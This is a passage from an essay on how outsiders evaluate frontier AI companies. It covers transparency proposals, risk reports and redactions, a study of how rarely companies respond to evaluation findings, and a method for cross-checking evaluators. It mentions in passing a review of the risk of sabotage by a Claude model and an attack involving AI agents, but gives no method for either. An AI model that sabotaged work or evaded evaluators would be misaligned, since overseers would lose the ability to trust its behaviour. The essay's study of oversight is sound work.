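She says a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack can interpret it about as well as she can. This seems a little generous, since OpenAI cut most of the quotations from the agents' reasoning and METR did not publish its prompts or code. But the report gave readers enough to see where its findings differed from those in OpenAI's report. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was much further from her standard because of the redactions.

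Her July essay discusses a proposal that goes much further. *Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a deal between the United States and China. Under what the group calls total research transparency, everyone could see roughly anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's researchers could run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

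Outsiders would then not have to justify each question in advance, and rivals' researchers, who know best what to look for, could point out bad practice. Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She likes the idea but expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Anyone who doubts that China would keep such a deal, or that governments could enforce it, also has good reason to prefer the limited system.

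Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research investigator in the Hugging Face case, has proposed something in between. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he asks companies to publish the important evidence for and against a risk of catastrophe. A risk report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and dangers the company can't rule out, but it would not have to estimate the overall risk.

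Greenblatt prefers this to a safety case, in which a company argues that its model is safe, because staff who set out to argue for safety will tend to find reasons for it. The main objection is that developers should carry the burden of proof. If a risk report contains little evidence of danger because the company hardly looked, people may conclude that the company can go ahead. Greenblatt accepts that developers carry the burden, but expects a demand for safety cases to produce mainly bad ones. His argument is persuasive for companies that will proceed anyway, but demanding safety cases would be much more valuable if a regulator could stop a company that failed to make its case.

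Under a published policy, Greenblatt would let companies redact very dangerous information and secrets that have little to do with risk. Independent reviewers would see the full version and say publicly whether each redaction was reasonable. METR did part of this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

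The companies argue that confidential review gives the public an informed opinion without giving secrets to criminals or competitors. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, and to share evidence as well as conclusions. OpenAI says outside testing protects against confirming its own beliefs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, but less so for a finding that the company's tests are poor, which no attacker could exploit.

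These arguments explain why a company might let evaluators in, but not why the public should believe the results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure access produces something useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the first set of transcripts the investigators received was too incomplete to support conclusions about the attack as a whole.

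### Whether companies act on the findings

Even good evidence changes little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by a research centre at Harvard in November 2026, looked for public signs that companies respond. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed the findings down in stages:

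| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that might be a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

The study counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new restriction, and publicly connected it to the finding. Governments did not do much better. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

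The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because a company that repaired a fault quietly, or without mentioning the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 unanswered findings, the true response rate would be 57% rather than 14%. But outsiders can't tell which findings those would be, and a buyer or regulator needs to know whether a particular fault still exists. A rule that companies must answer each serious finding within a set time, such as 60 days, would take them little effort and would let outsiders tell repaired faults from ignored ones. The study recommends formal procedures of this sort, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

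### Four options against the five conditions

The table compares each way of giving people data against the five conditions for a real check. "Vetted researchers" means people a regulator has approved, as under Article 40.

| Condition | Publication to everyone | Vetted researchers | Embedded evaluators | Confidential reports to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record exists | Only if the company ran the test and kept the results | Same | Evaluators can run new tests, but staff may write less down | Only if the law requires a record |
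| It is complete | Anyone can look for gaps, but can't demand the rest | A regulator can order release of data that researchers know to request | Good if evaluators can search freely, poor if the company limits them | Poor for short forms, better if officials can demand logs |
| Outsiders can interpret it | Often difficult without staff to ask | Easier if the company must explain the data | Easiest, if staff may talk | Depends on officials' expertise |
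| Release is tolerably safe | Yes for most ordinary test results, no for private conversations or dangerous content | Mostly, with secure access | Mostly | Mostly, though the government may have its own uses for the information |
| Someone can act | Anyone can object, but nobody has to respond | Researchers can publish, and the regulator can enforce access | The company can, if it wants to | Officials can, if the law gives them the power |

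People disagree most about whether embedded evaluators get a complete record. Probably no outsider has ever seen more than METR's staff at Anthropic do, as the companies' supporters can point out, but nobody can tell from that how much METR has not seen. An evaluator can find out only by comparing two sources, as with the message board and the transcripts, and Apollo or Transluce may lack a second source. A right to draw random samples from the company's own logs would help them more than another hundred selected documents.

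Embedding outsiders could also make records worse. Greenblatt mentions the worry that employees will share less with one another if an outsider might report what they say. He guesses that evaluators are less likely to leak than ordinary employees, but companies may not believe it. Publication carries the same risk, and probably more of it, because anyone could read what staff wrote.

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that a government, unlike an evaluator, can order a company to change its product. But in the Tamiflu and paroxetine cases, misleading claims continued even though a regulator had read the trials correctly. Secrecy also makes it hard to find out what the government is doing. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes an unpublished American framework for deciding which advanced models companies can release. The campaign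 group Protect Democracy requested the documents, sued, and received 132 pages, which in Marcus's view revealed very little.

The last cell for publication is also disputed. Open-data campaigners expected publicity to put pressure on institutions, but the Belfer figures, which come from findings that were already public, suggest that publicity alone often fails to produce a visible response. The count doesn't include later uses, though, and a court, a journalist or a later government can still use a public record years after the company has ignored it. Such later use made new analyses of the old paroxetine trial possible, though they came late.

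### Checking the evaluators

If only the evaluators have seen the data, their mistakes are as hard to find as the company's. In the Hugging Face case, METR found and reported mistakes by its own AI readers. A less careful evaluator might have missed them and written a report that looked just as convincing.

METR also does a large share of this work. It assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and wrote the Frontier Risk Report and the account of the July attack. If its staff share a mistaken assumption, the mistake could appear in all of this work. Greenblatt suggests letting several groups, chosen by published criteria to represent different views, review the same unredacted report. Group members might have to agree not to take money from any AI company for five years.

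Two teams can check each other without publishing anything sensitive. Suppose they separately read the same 1,000 transcripts. One team finds 40 failures and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 40, so it probably finds about half of all failures. Its 30 would then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 60. Together the teams found 50, so they both missed about 10. The public would need only the three counts to repeat this estimate. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

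The estimate assumes that the teams make different mistakes. If both use the same AI model to read the transcripts, they will tend to miss the same failures, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. The teams should therefore use different models, or have people read part of the sample. Neither team should see the other's list until both have finished.
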